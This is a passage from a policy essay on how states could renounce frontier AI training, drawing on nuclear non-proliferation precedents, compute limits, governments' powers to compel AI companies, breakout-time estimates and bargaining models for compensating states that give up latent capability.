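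Washington also tried to stop enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading to states that had broken no rules. After the Iranian and Libyan programmes came to light, it asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, to refuse the technology to any country that did not already have it. The group settled for looser criteria (Nephew 2026, *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*). In 2004 President Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that renounced both processes, and Goodman recalls that some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights.

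If an AI treaty copied Article IV and protected the peaceful use of AI, governments would similarly disagree about whether "use" included training, and those with clusters would say that it did.

### The Emirati renunciation

The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment before it had a nuclear industry. In 2008 it announced that it would rely on foreign fuel, and in 2009 it made this binding in an agreement with the United States. Article 7 of the agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Congress's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), bars the Emirates from having enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, and from any activity there "for, or relating to" either process. President Obama told Congress that no partner had previously accepted such an obligation in a U.S. agreement of this type.

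In return, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. If the Emirates breaks Article 7, Washington may stop cooperating, terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice, and demand the return of what it supplied, paying fair market value. The agreement lasts thirty years, but the ban continues for as long as American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country. Another article preserves the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so the Emirates could promise not to enrich without conceding that it had no right to.

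The United Arab Emirates gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors at Barakah and does not enrich uranium. A state can evidently have a civilian nuclear industry without the most important part of nuclear latency. But the Emirates had no enrichment plant or workforce to begin with, so its example is weak evidence of whether a state with a working plant would give it up.

The Emirates' promise also depends on what its neighbours get. Washington confirmed in 2009 that the Emirates' terms would be no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. In July 2026 Washington signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that leaves enrichment open, subject to a two-year joint study of whether enrichment would pay. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force this month. The agreement does not require the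 Additional Protocol, and Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that the inspections replacing it seem to cover only a limited number of sites. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026), the Emirates has the right to renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms.

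An AI version of Article 7 would let a state use AI as much as it liked but forbid it to keep the means of training models above an agreed limit. If the ban also covered everything "relating to" training, as the Emirati ban does for enrichment, it would apply to university courses and small experiments. Negotiators would also need a way to tell data centres that serve customers from those that train models.

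### Separating use from training

The simplest rule would allow chips that run models and ban chips that train them. A chip running a model passes each fragment of text through the weights without changing them. Training also requires the chip to store the intermediate results, work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, and combine those changes with those found by other chips. Designers could make chips that are good at running models and very inefficient at training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a hope for the future, because today's chips for running models are "not all sufficiently limited".

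Even perfect chips of this kind would not fully separate the two activities, because a model attempting tasks during refinement does the same kind of work as one answering customers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on refinement, a tenth of its limit on training as a whole.

A treaty could instead restrict how chips are connected. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each group of 64 chips holds a full copy. Each group trains on different text, and after every batch the groups must combine their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per weight, each group has to send two terabytes, which a good training cluster can do in under a second. If the treaty limited each group's outside connection to one gigabit a second, roughly a fast home internet line, sending the corrections would take about four and a half hours, and a run of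 100,000 batches would take fifty years. A group could still answer customers' questions, because a question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text.

That would still allow nearly all civilian services, but it assumes that training needs fast connections. Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that make a given limit harder to maintain. Such methods could greatly weaken a connection limit, so negotiators would need to review it often.

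Size limits are easier to understand and to check. Two of the proposals would ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to a single data centre with 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15. Even the larger site would need more than half a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Civilian services could operate under such a cap by spreading their customers over several sites. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that progress in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for large runs, which weakens any exemption for small sites. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

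### Limits on training and control by suppliers

A limit on training compute restricts how a state uses its chips but doesn't remove them. Universities and companies can still train any model that stays below the limit. Inspectors can check a declared run by repeating part of it. The developer saves the weights at intervals and declares its data and settings, and the inspector retrains from one saved copy to the next and compares the results. *How to Catch a GPU* expects monitoring of known sites to work even if the limit is lowered, since inspectors can track each chip and cut the power as a last resort. The cost would rise as more sites came under the rules. The paper considers only technical feasibility, and concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may cause problems before technical ones do.

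Training limits therefore work more like the inspections of Japan's fuel cycle than like the UAE's renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. The state keeps its latent capability, and the other parties rely on detecting a breakout early.

A state would keep less latent capability if foreign operators ran its data centres. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a "black box" enrichment plant, which Homeland Security News Wire suggests as a fallback if Washington lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. The host country gets the fuel without learning how to build or run the centrifuges. A foreign-run data centre would likewise provide computing without giving local engineers much practice. But centrifuge designs are secret, while a government that seized a data centre would have chips that anyone with the right skills could use.

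Licensing built into the chips could make seizing them less useful. Under one proposal, a chip could do a fixed amount of computation, then stop until its supplier issued a new licence. The chips would be like reactor fuel, which a country holds on its own soil but has to reorder. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that such licences would also reduce the need for on-site inspectors. Civilian users would notice no difference as long as the licences were renewed.

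Licensed access to models that foreign companies run abroad most clearly separates civilian AI use from latent capability. Customers get the models' answers but never hold the weights, and the country needs no large clusters. Inspectors would only have to confirm that it had none, which is among the easier verification tasks at the scale of a frontier data centre. The state could still collect answers as training data, but it could do little with them without chips. Licensed access is the closest AI equivalent to buying reactor fuel, and a government could accept it today without waiting for new chips.

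### The cost of depending on suppliers

Governments have good reasons to refuse such an arrangement. In the 1970s Iran lent France a billion dollars for the Eurodif enrichment plant and was to receive part of its output. The revolutionary government cancelled its nuclear contracts after 1979, and when it later asked for the uranium, France refused. Iran cites the affair as a reason not to trust enrichment abroad (Mills, 2026, *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*). Iran has an interest in making this argument because it hid much of its nuclear work at home, but a country that had hidden nothing could draw the same lesson.

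Dependence on foreign AI would be riskier than dependence on foreign uranium. A reactor runs for a year or more on each load of fuel, and its operator can store spare fuel, so a government that loses its supplier has time to find another. A foreign company can cut off access to its model within minutes. Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternative suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration makes enforcement easier, as Belfield says, but it also gives buyers reason to worry.

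A careful government would want open weights on its own disks and enough chips to run them, just as it would want spare fuel. In the example above, it would need 12,000 chips, which would make the country partly latent again. It could keep fewer by reserving them for hospitals, tax offices and other essential services. With 2,000 chips, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than thirty years, and even one of 10^25 would take almost four months.

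Suppliers can also treat similar customers differently. After the Saudi deal, an Iranian official complained that America "has a history of discrimination" over who may have a nuclear programme, according to *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026). A state that accepted AI without training would probably ask for an equal-terms clause like the Emirati one. One exception for a favoured neighbour could then reopen every other agreement in the region.

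### How latent is too latent

The Saudi agreement would cap enrichment below 5% at first and might raise the cap to 20% after further review, according to Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), which opposes the agreement. Latent AI capability can also be a matter of degree, and counting chips makes the differences easier to see. A country with 2,000 chips for essential services and a country with 120,000 chips for a busy software industry both have civilian AI, but the first would take sixty times as long to break out past a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

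The claim that civilian AI makes a state latent gets stronger with time if the treaty sets its limit at a fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. If the requirement is 10^27 FLOP at signing and falls threefold a year, the 12,000 chips that serve the public would take five years to train the forbidden model if they started at signing, but ten weeks if they started three years later.

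If the limit on training runs rises with the size of the leaders' runs, a state's civilian chips bring it closer to being able to do a forbidden run only if civilian demand grows faster than the leaders' runs. It might, because people are starting to use agents that work for hours at a time. Monitoring under the treaty would then have to track the growth of ordinary AI use as closely as the growth of research.

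## Private AI companies as a capability the state can call on

Most of the chips and engineers that a breakout would need belong to companies. In the example of the country of forty million, only the government signed the treaty, but a later cabinet that decided to break out would need the company that sells chatbots to do much of the work. How much the company adds to the state's latency depends on how soon the government could direct it and how well it would work under that direction.

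### Five ways to direct a company

Researchers who count latent nuclear states can mostly ignore who owns an enrichment plant and list it under the country where it stands, because that country's government can seize it. AI companies are harder to assign to a country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, and a British government that occupied the offices might get neither the chips nor the weights. A company could reasonably be counted toward a state's latent capability if the government could make it build a forbidden model before other states could stop it.

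The size of a state's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control the state has over it. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without getting a board seat, while a Chinese state fund got one with 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021. By November 2026 the US government held stakes in 40 companies, which Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls "bids for control". It could also take stakes in AI developers. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump promised in June to "look into" a public stake in AI developers, days after Senator Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest ones.

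A government can also hire a company. In late 1942 the US Army asked DuPont, a chemical company, to build the reactors that would make plutonium for the first bombs. DuPont did it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the first reactor was running in September 1944.

If a company refuses, a government may have a law that lets it order the work, or emergency powers to take over the company's management. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed a law in one day, a Saturday, that let ministers direct the Chinese-owned British Steel. A government can also apply informal pressure without a law, for example by threatening to withdraw contracts.

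### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives American presidents broad powers over industry. Its main power of compulsion is in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*, which lets the president require a company to put defence orders ahead of its other work, and to accept such orders if he finds it capable of carrying them out. The section also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. He doesn't have to declare an emergency first. But the power to require work excludes employment contracts, so he cannot use it to keep a company's engineers from leaving.

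Whether these powers reach an AI developer depends on what the government demands. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's case strongest when it wants an existing model ahead of other customers, and arguable when it wants that model without the usual contract terms. The case is weakest when the government wants a company to retrain a model, because the Act does not clearly authorise orders for things a company doesn't make. The regulations let companies reject such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Since refusing a valid order is a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to halt the order temporarily, which the court might do within days.

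Suppose the United States had renounced frontier AI and a president wanted to break out. The Defense Production Act would help him most with chips and least with people reluctant to take part. He could try to allocate data centres to one willing developer, much as the government rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War, although presidents have barely used the allocation power since. The Act would not let him take over the company. Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Outside a war, nationalisation would probably need a new law.

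The Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in forty years, one of them in October and November 2025. The latest expiry date was 30 September 2026, but the administration announced new uses of the Act in late October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

A House bill would let the government order work under the Defense Production Act only during declared emergencies and disasters. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's sponsors were thinking about industry, but the change would also help a treaty partner, because an American breakout that relied on the Act would have to begin with a public declaration.

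### China and France

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. An agency could plausibly use the law to demand a copy of a company's model weights for codebreaking, but ordering the company to spend a year training a new model would require a very broad reading of "intelligence work".

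The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 fits that purpose better, since it lets the state requisition civilian resources and assign production to companies. But the standing committee of the national legislature would normally have to decide on mobilisation first, and other countries would notice.

China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. A commission he chairs has overseen it since 2017. The policy encourages the armed forces to buy from private companies and share laboratories and standards with them, and the government's 2017 AI plan applies it to AI. As a policy, it does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts, argued in 2021 that officials in Washington overstated how far it had progressed.

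Chinese officials can often direct companies without a legal order. In November 2020, regulators stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history. Foreign governments would therefore be unwise to judge Beijing's control over its AI developers by the statutes alone.

Since August 2023, France's defence code has allowed the cabinet to requisition, by decree, any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a threat to the country's territory, population or essential activities. In principle, the government could order Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, to build a model and order its engineers to stay. No government has tried this on AI researchers, and they could obey but still do poor work.

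### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the United States tested how much control it had over an AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

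According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline on 24 February, telling him to agree by 5 p.m. on the 27th. He warned that the department would otherwise declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to drop the restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) broke the story the same day.

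Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation. In August the court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since the second treated the company as essential to national security.

On 25 September a different court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive if it builds restrictions into its product. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"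 during an active military conflict.

The appeals court upheld the government's power to stop buying, which is of little use when it wants a new model. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the Act can compel an AI developer to do anything. Seven months after the ultimatum, Anthropic still had not complied.

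Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the department's terms. A government with several companies needs only one to agree. If each company independently had a 50% chance of agreeing to a forbidden project, a government with four companies would have a 94% chance of finding a builder. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the number of capable developers in a country still matters a good deal, and the government in the chatbot example has only one.

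The dispute also shows how much control an ordinary contract had already given the government. The district court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions on the version of Claude that national security agencies used, or directly see what they did with it. A state that bought such a system before signing a treaty would keep it unless the treaty covered models the government already had.

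### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the government used a different power on the same company. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

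The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but it considered these bypasses minor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off everyone who isn't American.

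An order from Washington halted Anthropic's distribution of its models within a day, yet in the spring the government had failed to make the company drop two clauses from a contract. Companies can obey an order to stop with little effort, whereas building a model takes months of willing work. This is good for renunciation, because a government can probably restrain its companies quickly if it wants to keep its promise, and will need longer to mobilize them if it wants to break it. However, the order did not stop Anthropic from training models, and a ban on training would need its own legal basis.

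### Staff, owners and data centres out of reach

If a government takes over a company, the staff may leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft, and the board brought him back. Seizing a company for a secret weapons project could provoke a similar revolt. Security rules could also remove people who wanted to stay. The June order, for example, cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the newest models.

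Engineers might behave differently after an attack on their country, and some governments would not let them leave. In October 1946 the Soviet Union put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains east, overnight and without warning. Rocket engineers among them helped Soviet designers copy the V-2 missile. The first successful V-2 launch from Soviet soil came in 1947, and a Soviet-built version flew in 1948. So compulsion may be enough to reproduce a known design, but it is less promising for a breakout past a moving limit.

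When a state intervenes in a foreign-owned company, the owner's home country can retaliate. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips, and European carmakers began to run short. The minister suspended his order after seven weeks. He had legal authority over the head office but not over the factory he needed. A government would have the same problem if its AI company trained models in rented data centres abroad.

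### What happened to seized industries

Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", where AGI means AI that matches people at most work. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* also quotes him calling nationalisation unlikely on the current trajectory. Governments have quickly taken over many other industries, and output figures show that the results depended heavily on who stayed and who still supplied them.

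The quickest successful takeover was probably that of the American railways in the First World War. President Wilson announced it on 26 December 1917, and the government took control two days later. It kept most of the existing managers and raised wages. The railways carried slightly more freight in 1918 than in 1917, but the government lost over a billion dollars before returning them in 1920.

Mexico nationalised its foreign oil companies in March 1938. Their technicians left, the companies organised a boycott, and output fell 18%, from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to 38.5 million in 1938. Mexican workers kept the wells going and recovered more than half of the loss by 1940. Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. British staff left, and a British blockade kept buyers and tankers away. Output fell much further than in Mexico, by about 96%, from 242 million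 barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952.

The boycott explains most of the collapse of Iran's oil industry, but a government that wants a model for its own use doesn't need buyers. It does need electricity, spare chips and software, and for a state that imports these, Iran is a closer comparison than the railways. However, none of these industries depended on research. Unlike an oil well, which keeps flowing if its geologists resign, a training run may fail if it loses its engineers.

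### How long each route would take

With 250,000 chips, an experienced team needs about nine months to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A company that has lost its experienced people would need about 30 months, assuming OpenAI's 2024 ratio of total compute to final-run compute. The table then adds the time a government might need to gain control, which is a rough guess from the cases above. The upper value for a court fight is seven months, the time Anthropic's case took to reach an appeal ruling.

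| Route | Months to gain control | Months to the model if the team stays | Months to the model if the experienced people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company the state already controls | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Contract with a willing company | 1–3 | 10–12 | – |
| Informal pressure, if it works | 0–1 | 9–10 | 30–31 |
| Emergency takeover | 0–1 | 9–10 | 30–31 |
| Legal order that the company fights | 0–7 | 9–16 | 30–37 |

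Losing the team delays a project by about 21 months, three times the delay from the longest court fight. A government in a hurry would therefore do better to pay a company generously than to seize it. The exception is a project that must stay secret. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months, and a company starting from nothing would need 27 months in total if it had to get clearance before beginning.

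At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same company with its team intact would need less than a month. Gaining control would then take up most of the breakout time, so the courts would matter much more.

### What an agreement would have to cover

If a state can call on private companies for AI capability, its promise to give up frontier AI has to cover those companies too. In the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposes a treaty whose members would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on their territory. A rule limited to territory would leave out a company that trains its models abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has better wording, since its inspections cover peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere".

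Estimates of breakout time should include every chip the government could seize, whoever owns it. Model weights should count towards the latency of any state that could order the owner to hand over a copy. A data centre in one country whose owner is in another may then count towards both states' latency, which is sensible because either state might be able to use part of it.

Treaty partners would also want to know when a government's control over a company changes. A treaty could require a state to report when it buys a stake in a developer, compels one to do work, or pays for a large general-purpose model. The US government has some experience collecting this kind of information. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made developers report on their training runs, though President Trump has since rescinded it.

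Governments that are breaking out of a treaty will not report it, so companies and their employees need a right to tell the inspectors directly. The press reported the February ultimatum within hours, and the June order became public because Anthropic announced it. A Chinese company that received a similar demand from an intelligence agency would have a legal duty to keep it secret, and a treaty with China would have to override that duty.

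A government with no developer of its own could pay a company in a country outside the treaty to train a forbidden model and deliver the weights. Banning training at home would not prevent this, so the state would also have to promise not to commission such a model or accept one from anyone else.

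## What a retained capability does to the price of renunciation

Few governments would accept all these duties without compensation from the other parties. A mid-sized country would probably ask for money, protection or cheap access to foreign models. The more latency a state keeps, the less compensation it needs, but the other parties will also offer less because its promise is weaker. Latency therefore makes a deal easier only if it reduces what the state asks for by more than it reduces what the other parties offer.

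### The asking price and the offer

Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value if it renounced frontier AI and could never return. The units might be billions of dollars, although some of what it would lose, such as a fallback in a crisis, has no market price. If the state could break out tomorrow, it would lose almost nothing by waiting, so latency preserves nearly all of the 100 units. The longer its breakout time, the less latency preserves. The state's asking price for renunciation is the 100 units minus what latency preserves.

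The other parties are paying for time to notice a breakout and respond. Suppose a promise the state could never go back on is worth 120 to them, and a promise from a state that could break out overnight is worth nothing.

The rates in this example are invented too. Each extra month of breakout time removes about 8% of the value that latency still preserves, and about 15% of the danger that the other parties still face. If T is the breakout time in months,

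asking price = 100(1 − e^(−T/12))

highest offer = 120(1 − e^(−T/6))

The difference between them is the joint gain, which the two sides can share.

| Breakout time | Asking price | Highest offer | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.1 | 47.2 | 25.1 |
| 6 months | 39.3 | 75.9 | 36.5 |
| 10.5 months | 58.3 | 99.1 | 40.8 |
| 24 months | 86.5 | 117.8 | 31.3 |
| 60 months | 99.3 | 120.0 | 20.7 |

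The joint gain is largest at a breakout time of about 10.5 months, where any payment between 58 and 99 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Lengthening it further costs the state more than it benefits the others. Going from 12 months to 13, for example, costs the state 2.9 and gives the others 2.5. If the others could pay only 40, they would have to accept a breakout time of about six months, which would leave the state with more latent capability.

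Nuclear history gives some support for the idea that latent states ask for less in return for renunciation. Mattiacci and Jones found that latent states were more likely to give up a nuclear weapons programme, because they could restart it more cheaply. But latent states were also more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, so a state that asks for little isn't necessarily a safe one to make a deal with.

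### When the best deal leaves some latency

The best deal in the example leaves the state some latency for two reasons. The first months of breakout time help the others more than they hurt the state. The others also get most of their safety early, while the state's losses build up more slowly. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Best breakout time | Joint gain |
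|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months | 40.8 |
| The state has only 50 to lose | 18.8 months | 75.2 |
| The others' safety builds up as slowly as the state's losses | The longer the better | Rises towards 20 |
| The others' safety builds up half as fast as the state's losses | The longer the better, with no deal below 39 months | Rises towards 20 |
| The promise is worth only 50 to the others | No deal | None |

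If a state trusted its foreign suppliers, it might have only 50 to lose. It would then sell more of its latent capability, so a reliable supplier could do more than a larger payment to secure a deal with a state that keeps that capability as insurance.

Lengthening a state's breakout time quickly makes other states safer if inspectors can detect a breakout within weeks and governments can act soon afterwards. If detection and response both take years, a few extra months of breakout time add little safety, and the only deal worth making is one that removes nearly all of the state's latent capability.

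The last row shows a problem of shared benefits. The 120 is the combined benefit to all the countries that would be safer. If the largest of them gets only 50 of it, that country can't alone make a deal that leaves both sides better off, and each of the others will be tempted to let someone else pay.

Some changes affect the price but not the best breakout time. If fear of penalties already makes the promise worth 30 at any breakout time, the highest offer rises by 30 at all of them. Pressure on states that stay out lowers the asking price. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal under which an international body would certify countries' AI rules, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the state would lose 30 from being excluded, it would accept about 28 at a breakout time of 10.5 months instead of 58. But if a government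 would lose 45 in pride or votes by signing, whatever the terms, no deal in the example is possible.

The cost of monitoring also reduces the joint gain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is inversely proportional to the time others have to act on it. If monitoring costs 60/T units in the example, where T is the breakout time in months, the best breakout time rises from 10.5 months to a little over 12, and the joint gain after monitoring is about 36 units.

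Concessions could also go the other way. A state that expects to win an AI race has the most to lose by stopping, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a country that is behind could offer the leader concessions to bring it into a treaty.

### Why latency keeps the other side paying

A one-off price doesn't account for what happens after the signing. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly while one of them could build nuclear weapons. That state doesn't build if its rival can credibly threaten to attack. It also doesn't build if the weapons are too expensive, so the rival needn't offer concessions. When neither condition holds, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the state accepts.

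A simplified example with invented numbers shows why neither side cheats. Two states divide 100 units of income a year. The first gets 20 without the bomb and would get 50 with it. Building the bomb takes a year and costs 90 units, and both states value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The first state will refrain from building if it gets at least 40 a year. Its rival could save 20 this year by going back to offering 20, but the first state would then build, and the rival would give up 50 instead of 40 in every later year. That loss is worth 90 today, so the rival keeps offering 40.

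If building costs only 9, the deal fails. The state would want 49 a year, and paying that would spare the rival a loss of only 1 a year, so the rival would rather save 29 now and live with the bomb. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains the result in words: if the bomb is too cheap, the state gains too much bargaining power and its rival loses interest in concessions. A low building cost can hurt the state too. If building cost 27, the rival would only just be willing to pay 47 a year, which is worth 470 today. At a cost of 9 the state builds, and its income is worth only 461. A government with a very large cluster might therefore get a better deal if it gave up part of the cluster before the talks.

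A state that gives up too much has the opposite problem. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Spaniel argues that a rival would like to promise lasting concessions but will stop making them once the state can no longer build. If the state in the example expected to lose that ability next year, it would want about 180 extra now, nearly twice what the two states divide in a year, so it would probably build instead. Ukraine sent the last of its Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996 in return for reactor fuel, financial help and written assurances about its borders. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. It never had the missiles' launch codes, though, so its bargaining position may always have been weaker than it looked.

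A state that closed its cluster and let its engineers emigrate would find it hard to respond if its supplier raised the price of model access. Keeping some latent capability gives a state a way to respond, and so protects the payments it receives for giving up frontier AI.

The type of limit determines how long this protection lasts. If better methods cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability threefold a year, that cost would fall from 90 to below 27 after about 13 months, and the rival would lose its reason to pay. Under a moving limit, the rival could stop paying because the state's ageing chips had become less of a threat. Governments that foresaw either outcome would insist on terms that changed over time, or refuse to sign.

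### Early deals and late deals

How far a programme has advanced also affects whether a deal is possible. Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), argue that states can make a deal only if costly conflict would follow without one. They expect most deals either early, when the weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, while a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict and must offer more to the state giving up its programme. They report that the historical record supports these predictions.

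The two kinds of enforcement may explain why deals are rarer with states halfway to a bomb. Sanctions may no longer restrain such a state, but its rival is not yet alarmed enough to attack as soon as it cheats. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), an earlier paper by the same pair, models a rival that watches a programme and attacks only once the bomb seems imminent. A state at this middle stage therefore has some time before it has to choose.

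The Emirates and Iran fit the pattern. The Emirates settled early and got little more than a loose promise of fuel. Iran settled late, kept some of its centrifuges and won relief from sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because part of what Iran gained was the removal of penalties that the Emirates had never faced.

A state that expects a generous deal later may refuse an early offer and keep working. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, nevertheless advised Washington to offer its partners inducements as early as possible to give up their enrichment plans, before they had built anything that was hard to trade away. He thought this might work on Saudi Arabia and Jordan but probably not on Japan or South Korea. The Emirates and Taiwan had accepted a ban on enrichment, while Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had resisted one. Saudi Arabia has since won better terms than the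 Emirates without building an enrichment plant, so its political weight seems to have mattered more than its latency.

### Payment schedules

At a breakout time of 10.5 months, splitting the joint gain equally gives a price of about 79. If the others paid it all at signing, the state could keep the money, break out and recover the 58 units of value it had given up. Paying in instalments removes this temptation. At an interest rate of 10%, 79 units is equivalent to 7.9 a year forever. Each year the state would give up value worth 5.8, and the others would get safety worth 9.9. Each side would come out about 2 ahead every year, so neither would want to be the first to stop.

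Paying in instalments works less well against a state with a short breakout time. Suppose the others discover a breakout after three months and stop paying. A state that needs 10.5 months to build the forbidden model would go seven and a half months without payments before it had the model, while a state that needs three months would have the model by the time the payments stopped.

An end date also weakens instalments. Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse could prepare to expand before it expires. The other parties could hold back a large last instalment until a year or two after the expiry date and pay it only if the state had not broken out by then.

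The side that promised compensation may also default. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. Oil shipments often arrived late and nobody finished the reactors, though North Korea was itself secretly working on uranium enrichment. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, recommended that presidents consult Congress more closely on such deals so that later politicians would be less likely to undo them. In global health, countries that share genetic resources with foreign researchers usually don't get the promised benefits, according to *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Tech Policy Press).

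One remedy is to take the payments out of the payer's control. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If a neutral trustee held the shares, the payer couldn't cut off the income on its own, and the trustee could suspend payments if inspectors found a breakout.

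The form of payment can also undo the purpose of the deal. GovAI distinguishes sharing resources, access to AI and financial proceeds, and points out that sharing resources helps countries build their own AI. If the others paid in chips that doubled the state's cluster and cut its breakout time from 10.5 months to just over five, the promise would be worth 70 to them instead of 99. Money is safer only if the state can't buy chips with it. Access to models adds less latent capability and is easy to withdraw, so it suits the payer best, though it is also the form the recipient would worry about most.

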